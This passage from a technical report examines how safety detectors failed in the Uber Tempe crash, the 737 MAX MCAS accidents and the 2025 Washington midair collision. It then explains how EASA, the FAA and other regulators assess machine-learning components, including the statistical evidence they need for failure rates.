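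The designers had assumed that crews would always follow an advisory. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that the system's philosophy allows no other procedure once an advisory is issued. But the BFU found that the written rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not specify which to follow.

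There had been warnings before the collision. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted an advisory. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes another contradictory instruction and tells all crews to follow advisories, but EUROCONTROL was still preparing it when the collision happened.

In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A later version of TCAS was also better at reversing its advisories when one aircraft doesn't comply. The rule removed the contradiction, but the European radar records show that many pilots still don't respond in the way the system was designed for.

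### Uber's test car, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the case page of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, the road was dry and lit, and the car was approaching at 45 mph. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

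The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. With braking at 8 m/s² and the usual 0.3 s to process data and build brake pressure, it could have stopped if it had decided to brake 1.6 s before impact. The software therefore had about 4 s to recognise the danger.

During that time, the software switched between labels for the pedestrian, including "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each label led to a different prediction of how the object would move, and the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that after each change, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object and lost the record of where they had been. As a result, the software never predicted a clear path for a person who was moving steadily across the road.

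The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact. A feature called action suppression then held back braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because it used hard braking only when that could prevent the collision completely, not when it could only reduce the impact speed. Full braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph, instead of roughly 40.

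Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to cover such gaps. The operator had been looking at a phone, took hold of the steering wheel just before impact and braked after it. Even an attentive operator could have done little in the 0.2 s between the alert and the impact. The NTSB's preliminary findings, however, had stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator at all, according to ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*.

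Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between the Volvo's radar and Uber's sensors. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but the results suggest that Uber removed a working safeguard before its own was ready.

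Arizona had not required anyone to approve the software, so the only argument that it was safe came from Uber. After the crash, the company removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. It read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, for up to about 9 s at a time. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again 5 s after they released the switch.

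On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it repeatedly before losing control. All 189 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. The preliminary report by Ethiopian investigators gives the sequence:

- Shortly after take-off, one sensor jumped to 74.5° while the other read about 15°.
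- Some 75 s later, MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 s. It did so again 20 s after the first activation began.
- At 35 s after the first activation, the first officer called for the switches that cut power to the tail's electric motor. This was the procedure Boeing had emphasised after the Lion Air crash.
- The switches stopped MCAS, but the crew could not move the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying.
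- More than two and a half minutes after that call, the motor was working again and the crew used it briefly. MCAS activated once more, and the recording ended 24 s later.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within about 4 s. Because of this assumption, Boeing rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed the system to depend on a single sensor.

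Before the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, there was already evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough to a false activation of MCAS, the automated system that pushed the nose down. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 s to respond and called the result catastrophic, according to a congressional investigation. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of false activation had left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. In both accidents, the crew also had a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The tests measured how pilots respond to one clear problem, which is much easier than what these crews faced.

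In the redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so the software doesn't need to work out which sensor is right. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for pilots.

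Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act a month later. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the law also led to a rule, in force since May 2024, that requires aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks.

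### Washington, January 2025

That NTSB report is about the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The airliner was landing at night on a runway whose approach path crossed a helicopter route. A helicopter flying over the Potomac's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would still have passed only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

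About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had not positively identified it. Twenty-six seconds before the collision, a conflict alert began in the control tower. Six seconds later, the controller asked the crew whether they could see the airliner. A moment after that, the controller told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter pilots had pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 s, which blocked those words.

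The airliner's TCAS announced "Traffic. Traffic." 19 s before impact, at 448 feet. The spoken alert did not say where the traffic was, so the pilots would have had to look at a display to find out, during a demanding turn to land. They were also trained not to manoeuvre on this alert alone. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 s to recognise a collision course and get the aircraft to respond, which left 6.5 s to find a dark helicopter against city lights. The crew pulled up about one second before impact.

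TCAS issued no climb order because it blocks climb and descend orders below 900 feet during descent. Its designers chose that limit to prevent nuisance alarms, since aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger orders in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of those alarms, but nobody changed the limit. The design therefore relied on controllers, and on pilots seeing other aircraft, to keep aircraft apart near the ground, and both failed that night.

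Two newer systems, ADS-B and ACAS X, could have helped. With ADS-B, aircraft broadcast their position and speed ("ADS-B Out"), and equipment that receives these broadcasts ("ADS-B In") shows nearby traffic. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, and its versions include Xa for airliners and Xr for helicopters. The table gives the results of the investigation's simulations.

| Equipment | Result in this encounter |
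|---|---|
| ADS-B In on the airliner | Spoken alerts with direction and distance at 59 s and 35 s |
| ACAS Xa, current limits | "Traffic" alert about 8 s earlier, but no order to climb |
| TCAS, with orders allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision down by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, with orders allowed down to 300 feet | Risk down by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Risk down by more than 50% |

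A detector adds nothing to a safety argument if nobody can see or hear its warnings in time. The helicopter crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 s before impact, but Army pilots rarely checked the tablets during low flight, and the helmets couldn't play the sound.

The percentages are based on pilots following every order within 5 s, which is optimistic. They measure the risk of passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, because the simulation didn't represent the aircraft's size. Even so, the two ACAS Xa results differ widely, and the better software would have given no order under the old height limit.

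None of this was available for the airliner. The standard for ACAS Xa had existed since 2018, but Europe didn't accept it until March 2025, and manufacturers would not fit equipment they couldn't certify there. The FAA had also declined to require more ADS-B equipment, telling the NTSB in November 2024 that the existing rules were adequate.

### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB placed most of the blame on the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to review it, and the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It listed the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor. Of its 50 new recommendations, several concern detectors:

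- ADS-B In, with alerts the crew can hear, for all aircraft that must have ADS-B Out, including military ones
- traffic alerts that state where the other aircraft is
- ACAS X on new airliners and, by retrofit, on existing ones
- a study of whether ACAS Xa can safely give orders at lower heights, followed by retrofits if it can
- ACAS Xr for helicopters near the busiest airports, once the standard is ready

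In December 2026, 47 of the 50 remained open, according to Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*.

Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. Reuters' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026) reports that the House then voted 264–133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed to pass it. In April, the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396–10, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026). Negotiators agreed on the civilian provisions in November but still disagreed about military aircraft, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026).

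They settled that dispute on 7 December. The agreed bill would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on nearly all aircraft that must broadcast their position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says that routine and training flights would no longer qualify for the military's exemption from broadcasting. According to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026), Congress had not yet passed the bill, which could give some operators up to two more years to install built-in systems.

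ADS-B In would give crews earlier and clearer warnings, but it doesn't issue climb or descent commands. Even if the bill passes, the 900-foot limit will stay until the FAA acts on the NTSB's other recommendations.

### From one accident to a failure rate

Investigators can establish how a detector failed and which assumption was wrong. One well-documented accident is enough to refute a claim that a type of failure can't happen, but it provides much less evidence about how often that failure will happen.

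After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. It assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to cope with a false activation. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. MCAS is known to have acted on a faulty sensor on three flights. Two crashed, and on the other, the day before the Lion Air crash, the crew recovered. If the FAA's assumption had been right, the chance of two or more crashes in three such flights would have been about 0.03%. Two in three isn't a reliable failure rate either, because the crashes are the reason anyone looked for such flights.

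Accident reports also leave out the accidents that a detector prevented. TCAS issued about 15 climb or descend orders a month within 10 nautical miles of the Washington airport in the two years around the collision. Some may have prevented a collision and others were probably unnecessary, but nobody investigated each one closely enough to tell which were which.

The simulations replayed an encounter already known to end in a collision, so they couldn't show how often lowering the 900-foot limit would lead to needless climb orders during normal landings. Aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. The FAA could replay those encounters with a lower limit and count the unnecessary orders before deciding whether to change the limit.

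## How certification bodies assess learned components

MCAS behaved as its written requirements specified, so an assessor could have found its weaknesses by questioning those requirements. Written requirements don't cover most of a neural network's behaviour, so assessors have to examine the data, the training and the test results instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published one of the most detailed methods for doing this.

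### Levels of AI

In Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper, EASA sorts systems by how much authority they take from the person using them.

| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under active supervision | Partial |
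| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None |

A later summary by EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to a decision. A system's level reflects the most it can do, and an applicant in doubt must assume the higher level.

A network that produced TCAS-style advisories would probably be Level 1B, since the pilot flies the manoeuvre. A detector that acts by itself within a second is harder to classify, but it belongs in Level 3, which Issue 02 doesn't cover. Level 2 assumes that a person monitors the system and can intervene in every action. An F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS, which suggests Level 2, but an unconscious pilot can neither monitor the system nor intervene.

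EASA also limits how much harm a learned component's failure could cause. In aviation, each piece of software or hardware has a development assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect of its failure. Level A is for failures that could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and networks that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. TCAS software normally has to meet level B, so a learned replacement wouldn't yet be eligible.

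The network must also be frozen before approval, so it can't keep learning in flight. EASA doesn't let engineers justify a lower assurance level for one part of a learned component because another part backs it up, as they sometimes can in an ordinary design. EASA attributes its caution to the lack of operating experience and of accepted methods for the strictest levels.

### Which documents are binding

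| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 01 | December 2021 | Guidance |
| Special Condition SC-AI-01 | 19 April 2022 | Binding on applicants to whom EASA applies it |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | 6 March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance |

EASA can make the Concept Paper, which is not binding by itself, a condition of approval for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) applied Issue 01 in this way after applicants proposed to put neural networks into small aircraft. It requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in Issue 01's main chapter.

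The Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is the first step towards general rules. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of aviation rules EASA intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

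The pressure to write rules comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, its requirements for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest. The Act applies to aircraft only through aviation law, so EASA has to write the detailed rules for them.

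### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of each part and then the whole. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W, and calls the added work learning assurance. This work is meant to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the component performs well enough on inputs that were not used to develop it.

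**Operational design domain.** The applicant describes the conditions in which the whole system will work, then those in which the learned component will work. The component's domain can be narrower, for instance if the network is unreliable in heavy rain. It also includes sensor properties such as brightness and blur. The applicant must provide a way to detect conditions outside the domain and keep the aircraft safe when they occur.

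**Data requirements.** The applicant states in advance how accurate, traceable and complete the data must be, and who may label them. To check completeness, engineers can divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Eight conditions with five ranges each give 390,625 combinations, and most datasets will have no examples for many of them. For the network's performance, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of conditions, which takes only 700 combinations of two ranges. That is practical, but a network that fails only when low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach coincide could pass.

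The data must also be representative, meaning that each condition appears about as often as it does in real flight. This can conflict with completeness, because a dataset with as many snowy images as clear ones helps find weaknesses in snow but gives a misleading average score when snow is rarer in flight. An assessor should therefore ask for results in each condition as well as the average.

Before training, the applicant records the type of network, the learning method and the target performance. The developers then repeat the training with small changes to the data or the starting values. If the resulting networks behave very differently, the one they chose may have done well by luck.

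Developers train the network on one dataset, compare versions on another, and keep a third for the final test. The applicant also has to check how the trained network responds to sensor noise, difficult conditions such as fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to mislead it. EASA regards formal proof as promising for these checks but notes that current methods seem limited to small regions around particular inputs.

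If the network fails the final test and the developers correct it, they may need a new test set. They now know which cases it got wrong, so a better score on the same cases is weaker evidence. A new test set is expensive if the data come from real flights. An assessor should ask how many times anyone ran the final test.

The network installed on the aircraft is a converted copy of the one that was trained. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, may round the network's numbers to save memory, and run it on a different processor with different software. After rounding, a frame that scored 0.501 could score below the operating threshold of 0.500. The applicant therefore has to repeat the performance, noise and adverse-condition tests on the converted network and explain any differences. EASA admits that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover graphics processors, which many networks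 use.

### Evidence about unseen inputs

Good test results are useful only if they carry over to new inputs. EASA asks applicants for a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate in development and the error rate in service. One way to get it is from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the network can fit. A network that can fit almost anything may have memorised its training data, so a large d weakens the guarantee.

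For a network with d equal to one million and trained on one million images, the formula limits the gap only to 83 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Lowering that limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

The alternative is to use the separate test set and ignore the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. This method is clearly better, but it requires independent images, and 15,000 frames from a dozen landings are not independent. One percentage point is also a wide margin for a detector that is allowed to fail only once in 1,000 approaches.

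EASA identified several areas in which applicants lacked practical ways to meet its objectives. Its research project on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) studied three of them: generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. The project's methods include plots that compress many conditions into two or three dimensions, so that gaps in the data appear as empty areas. Other methods measure how similar the test set is to the training set, or identify kinds of input so complex that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them.

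These tools are good for finding gaps but can't show that there are none. A two-dimensional plot of eight conditions can look evenly filled even if no image combines low sun with a wet runway. EASA draws a similar conclusion from the project, which found that judging completeness takes several methods and extensive expert work in most cases. An applicant therefore can't use a single score to show that a dataset is complete, and two competent assessors might disagree about whether it is.

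### Explanations and monitoring in service

EASA distinguishes explanations for the people who use a system from explanations for developers, assessors and accident investigators. Explanations for users matter less when there are only a few seconds to act, because a pilot who has just heard "Climb, climb" has no time to read one. Developers have more time and can, for example, produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. If the map for a runway detector highlights a car park beside the runway, the network has probably learned the wrong cue. A map that highlights the runway is much weaker evidence that the network has learned the right one, because it covers only the images that someone chose to examine.

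Before approval, applicants also have to plan how they will monitor the detector in service. They choose what to record, what results to expect, and how large a deviation should trigger an investigation. If an approval assumes misleading guidance on one approach in 1,000, and the fleet flies 2,000 approaches a month, the operator should expect two such failures a month. If six or more in a month trigger an investigation, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every five years. If the true rate triples, an investigation will usually start within two months.

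This requirement depends on noticing the detector's failures, which is hard if no other equipment monitors for the same danger. Other industries could copy it more easily than any other part of the framework. NHTSA closed its four-year inquiry into Teslas without a false-braking rate, which a similar requirement would have made the manufacturer produce.

### A runway detector and its pass mark

EASA tested its objectives on a landing aid from Daedalean, which the agency and the FAA had each studied earlier. The system is for light aircraft in daylight and clear weather. A camera on the nose films the view ahead, and a network marks the four corners of the runway in a 512 by 512 pixel image. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position and its distance from the correct glide path, then smooths the result over successive frames. The system is Level 1A because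 it shows the guidance to the pilot on a display, and connecting it to the autopilot would raise the level.

An applicant for such a system would submit:

- a description of who uses it, when, and what happens if it fails
- the operational design domain, with ranges for altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast
- images with the corners marked, and evidence that independent reviewers checked a sample of them
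- a division of the data by runway and landing, so that the network can't pass just by recognising runways it saw in training
- a test set that a separate group prepared and that the developers couldn't see
- training records, test results, and an analysis of how an error in the corners changes the calculated position
- a plan to compare the guidance with satellite positioning and radio landing aids in service

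The example doesn't include the full requirements of a real application. Its safety assessment also finds that the system could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the class just below catastrophic. This is a problem on a large aircraft, where such a failure normally calls for level B, which EASA doesn't yet accept for a network. The rules for the lightest aircraft are looser and can allow level C, so the same network might be eligible there.

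EASA sets out nine steps for turning a safety objective into requirements on the network. In outline, the applicant defines what counts as a failure, decides how often it may happen, allows for the protection that other equipment gives, and adds a margin for the generalisation gap.

1. The system fails if it shows a glide path that is wrong by more than half a degree and gives no warning. Two kilometres from touchdown, half a degree puts the aircraft about 17 m too high or too low.
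2. The safety assessment allows this on one approach in 100,000.
3. Conventional software compares the result with satellite positioning and blocks 99% of such errors.
4. The network itself may therefore fail on one approach in 1,000.
5. At 95% confidence, the pass mark is 2,995 independent approaches without a failure.

The pass mark depends mostly on step 3. Without credit for the check, the network would have to complete about 300,000 approaches without a failure. To claim the credit, the applicant must also show that the check blocks 99% of network failures, which takes 299 failures, all of them blocked. At one failure per 1,000 approaches, collecting 299 in real flight would take 299,000 approaches, so the credit doesn't reduce the testing unless the applicant can produce realistic failures in simulation or by altering recorded images. An assessor should examine most closely how the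 applicant produced those failures.

The pass mark also has to be based on the error that endangers the aircraft. For the Daedalean example, EASA mentions the share of real runways that the network finds, the share of its detections that are right, and how well its box around the runway overlaps the correct box. These measures help developers choose between networks, but a box can overlap the runway almost perfectly and still lead to a bad glide path. EASA concedes in a footnote that linking a network's probabilities to a safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

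### The draft industry standard and the American position

EASA's guidance needs an industry standard that details how to comply with it. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing one together, ED-324/ARP6983. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why DO-178C, the current software standard, isn't enough. DO-178C requires tests that exercise all the code, but processing a single image uses every unit in a network, so one test can achieve full coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network.

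The draft keeps DO-178C for the code that runs the network and adds a layer above it for data, training and verification of the trained model. It also requires applicants to check that the converted network still behaves like the original after integration, because testing the pieces separately can't show this. It covers only levels C and D because the committee hasn't agreed on an approach for A and B.

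Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page lists the group's next meeting for 7 December. Documents with supporting information and worked cases are due in June 2027, so early users will have the requirements without the examples. EASA had worried that the standard wouldn't arrive in time for its own rules.

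The FAA is starting from individual projects. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants use existing procedures wherever they work, and the agency settles new questions in an "issue paper" for each project. Like EASA, it is beginning with frozen networks and low-risk functions. In the best-known case, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA and the company agreed on the evidence needed for approval at level D. The network was not treated more leniently for being a small part of a larger system. However, it only gives advice, and a poor cruising altitude is much less dangerous than failing to detect a possible collision.

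The FAA also objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed network and provide evidence on each. These requirements include the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much a small input change alters the output, and what the network does outside its domain.

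The two agencies' requirements overlap. Both want complete data and measurements of the finished network, which EASA requires on the aircraft's own hardware. In practice, a European applicant can read most of the requirements in advance, while an American one has to negotiate them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that applicants may have to do much of the work twice. They have an interest in a single process, but the warning is reasonable because a test set that satisfies one agency may not satisfy the other.

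### Cars, machinery and medical devices

| Route | Who judges the evidence | Where the pass mark comes from | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| European aircraft | EASA | The severity of a failure | Assessed again |
| Cars | A technical service under UN rules; the manufacturer in the United States | Track tests, plus targets that the manufacturer sets | Return to the authority under UN rules if they affect the approval |
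| Machinery in the EU | A notified body for some learned components | The required safety integrity level | Assessed again if they affect the approved design |
| Medical devices in the United States | FDA | Performance goals for the type of device | Allowed without a new application if they follow an agreed plan |

For cars, ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A braking system can also fail when nothing is broken, for example when its camera mistakes a shadow for a lorry. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such failures. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They also set their own target, such as a distance to drive without a dangerous false alarm. ISO/PAS 8800, published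 in December 2024, adds guidance on learned components, including their data, safety requirements and monitoring in service.

These documents are a sensible basis for a carmaker's safety argument, but neither UN Regulation 152 nor FMVSS 127 requires carmakers to follow them, so a buyer or regulator can't assume that a car with automatic braking meets either document. A target that the manufacturer chose deserves more scrutiny than one set by law. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires.

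EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. Makers of most machines can certify their own products, but a notified body has to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the maker followed all the relevant standards. Such a component might be a camera that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close.

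The term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It could mean a component that keeps learning in use, which aviation regulators refuse to approve at all, or any component that got its behaviour from training. Under the first meaning, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the network. That would be a poor result, because a frozen network can miss a person just as easily as one that is still learning.

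Notified bodies lack a settled standard to assess against. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but otherwise barely covers AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need extra methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist. The report is guidance, and ISO and IEC have been drafting a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

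A given SIL is harder to prove when the detector has to act often. For a robot that people rarely approach, SIL 2 allows one failure in 100 demands, and 299 demands without a failure are enough to show this at 95% confidence. If people walk past all day, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, and showing that takes 3 million hours without one.

American law has allowed predetermined change control plans for medical devices since December 2022. To get a plan approved, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. A defibrillator manufacturer could, for instance, plan to retrain its network every year on new recordings of rapid tachycardia and release the result only if it met stated limits for every rhythm.

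This is the best answer so far to the problem that each update invalidates earlier tests, but an inadequate detector can pass by chance if a company tests enough versions. A detector that recognises only 87% of coarse fibrillation still has about a one-in-ten chance of passing the AHA's test. If a company trained 20 such versions and tested each on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one passed would be about 88%. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and someone outside the development team should hold the test recordings.

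### Learned detectors in service

Avive's defibrillator is a clear example of an approved detector that uses a learned component to decide about a dangerous action. The FDA judged it against performance goals and gave it no integrity level, because American medical device law doesn't use them. Many cars with approved automatic braking also use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, but the approval covers the whole car and doesn't give the network its own integrity level.

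In aviation, the Collins network has an agreed route to approval at level D, but it isn't a danger detector. EASA's Daedalean case is a trial of the guidance, not an approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025 but didn't name the products or their levels. A manufacturer that advertises a "certified" learned detector should therefore be able to say which function the certificate covers and at what level. A certificate for the processor or the development process is much weaker evidence than one for the detector.

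### Process evidence and failure rates

Critics of learning assurance can point out that a developer might follow every step and still produce a bad network, because careful records, independent labels and a well-chosen architecture don't measure how often a detector misses a pedestrian. Defenders usually reply that testing can't establish the lowest failure rates either, and that aviation already relies on process evidence for ordinary software. EASA confirms that safety assessments include calculated failure rates for hardware, but not normally for software.

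How far the reply holds depends on the assurance level. The table uses the customary limits for large aircraft and the rule of three.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | One in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | One in 100,000 | 300,000 |
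| D | Minor | One in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The reply fails at levels C and D. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could cover the 300,000 hours in one year, with the network running in the background and its output hidden from the crew. Using recorded flights could shorten this further. EASA will at first accept learned components only at these levels, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a measured failure rate for every learned component now eligible in Europe. EASA's framework is close to this position, since it requires a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure will occur if the safety assessment needs numbers. The FAA is right to want that estimate at the centre of the application.

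Process evidence is still necessary at those levels because it shows that the measurement supports the applicant's claim. A failure rate is worthless if the developers had already seen the test cases, if the labels were wrong, or if the aircraft carries a different version of the network than the one tested.

At levels A and B, the reply is correct but doesn't help the applicant. Testing can't show that a network meets the limit, and process evidence is less well supported for networks than for ordinary software, which assessors can read line by line and which has been in service for decades. Until that changes, a designer who wants to use a network in such a function has to put a conventional monitor around it and base the certification argument mainly on the monitor.

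Service records from assurance levels C and D could gradually supply the missing evidence on whether networks developed this way fail about as often as their makers expected. EASA already wants applicants to predict failure rates and then collect data in operation. If it also published the predictions beside the results, assessors could compare the two. Several years of good agreement would be a fair argument for trying such networks at level B. Because a failure at levels C and D is unlikely to kill anyone, assessors could discover poor predictions there with less risk to life.
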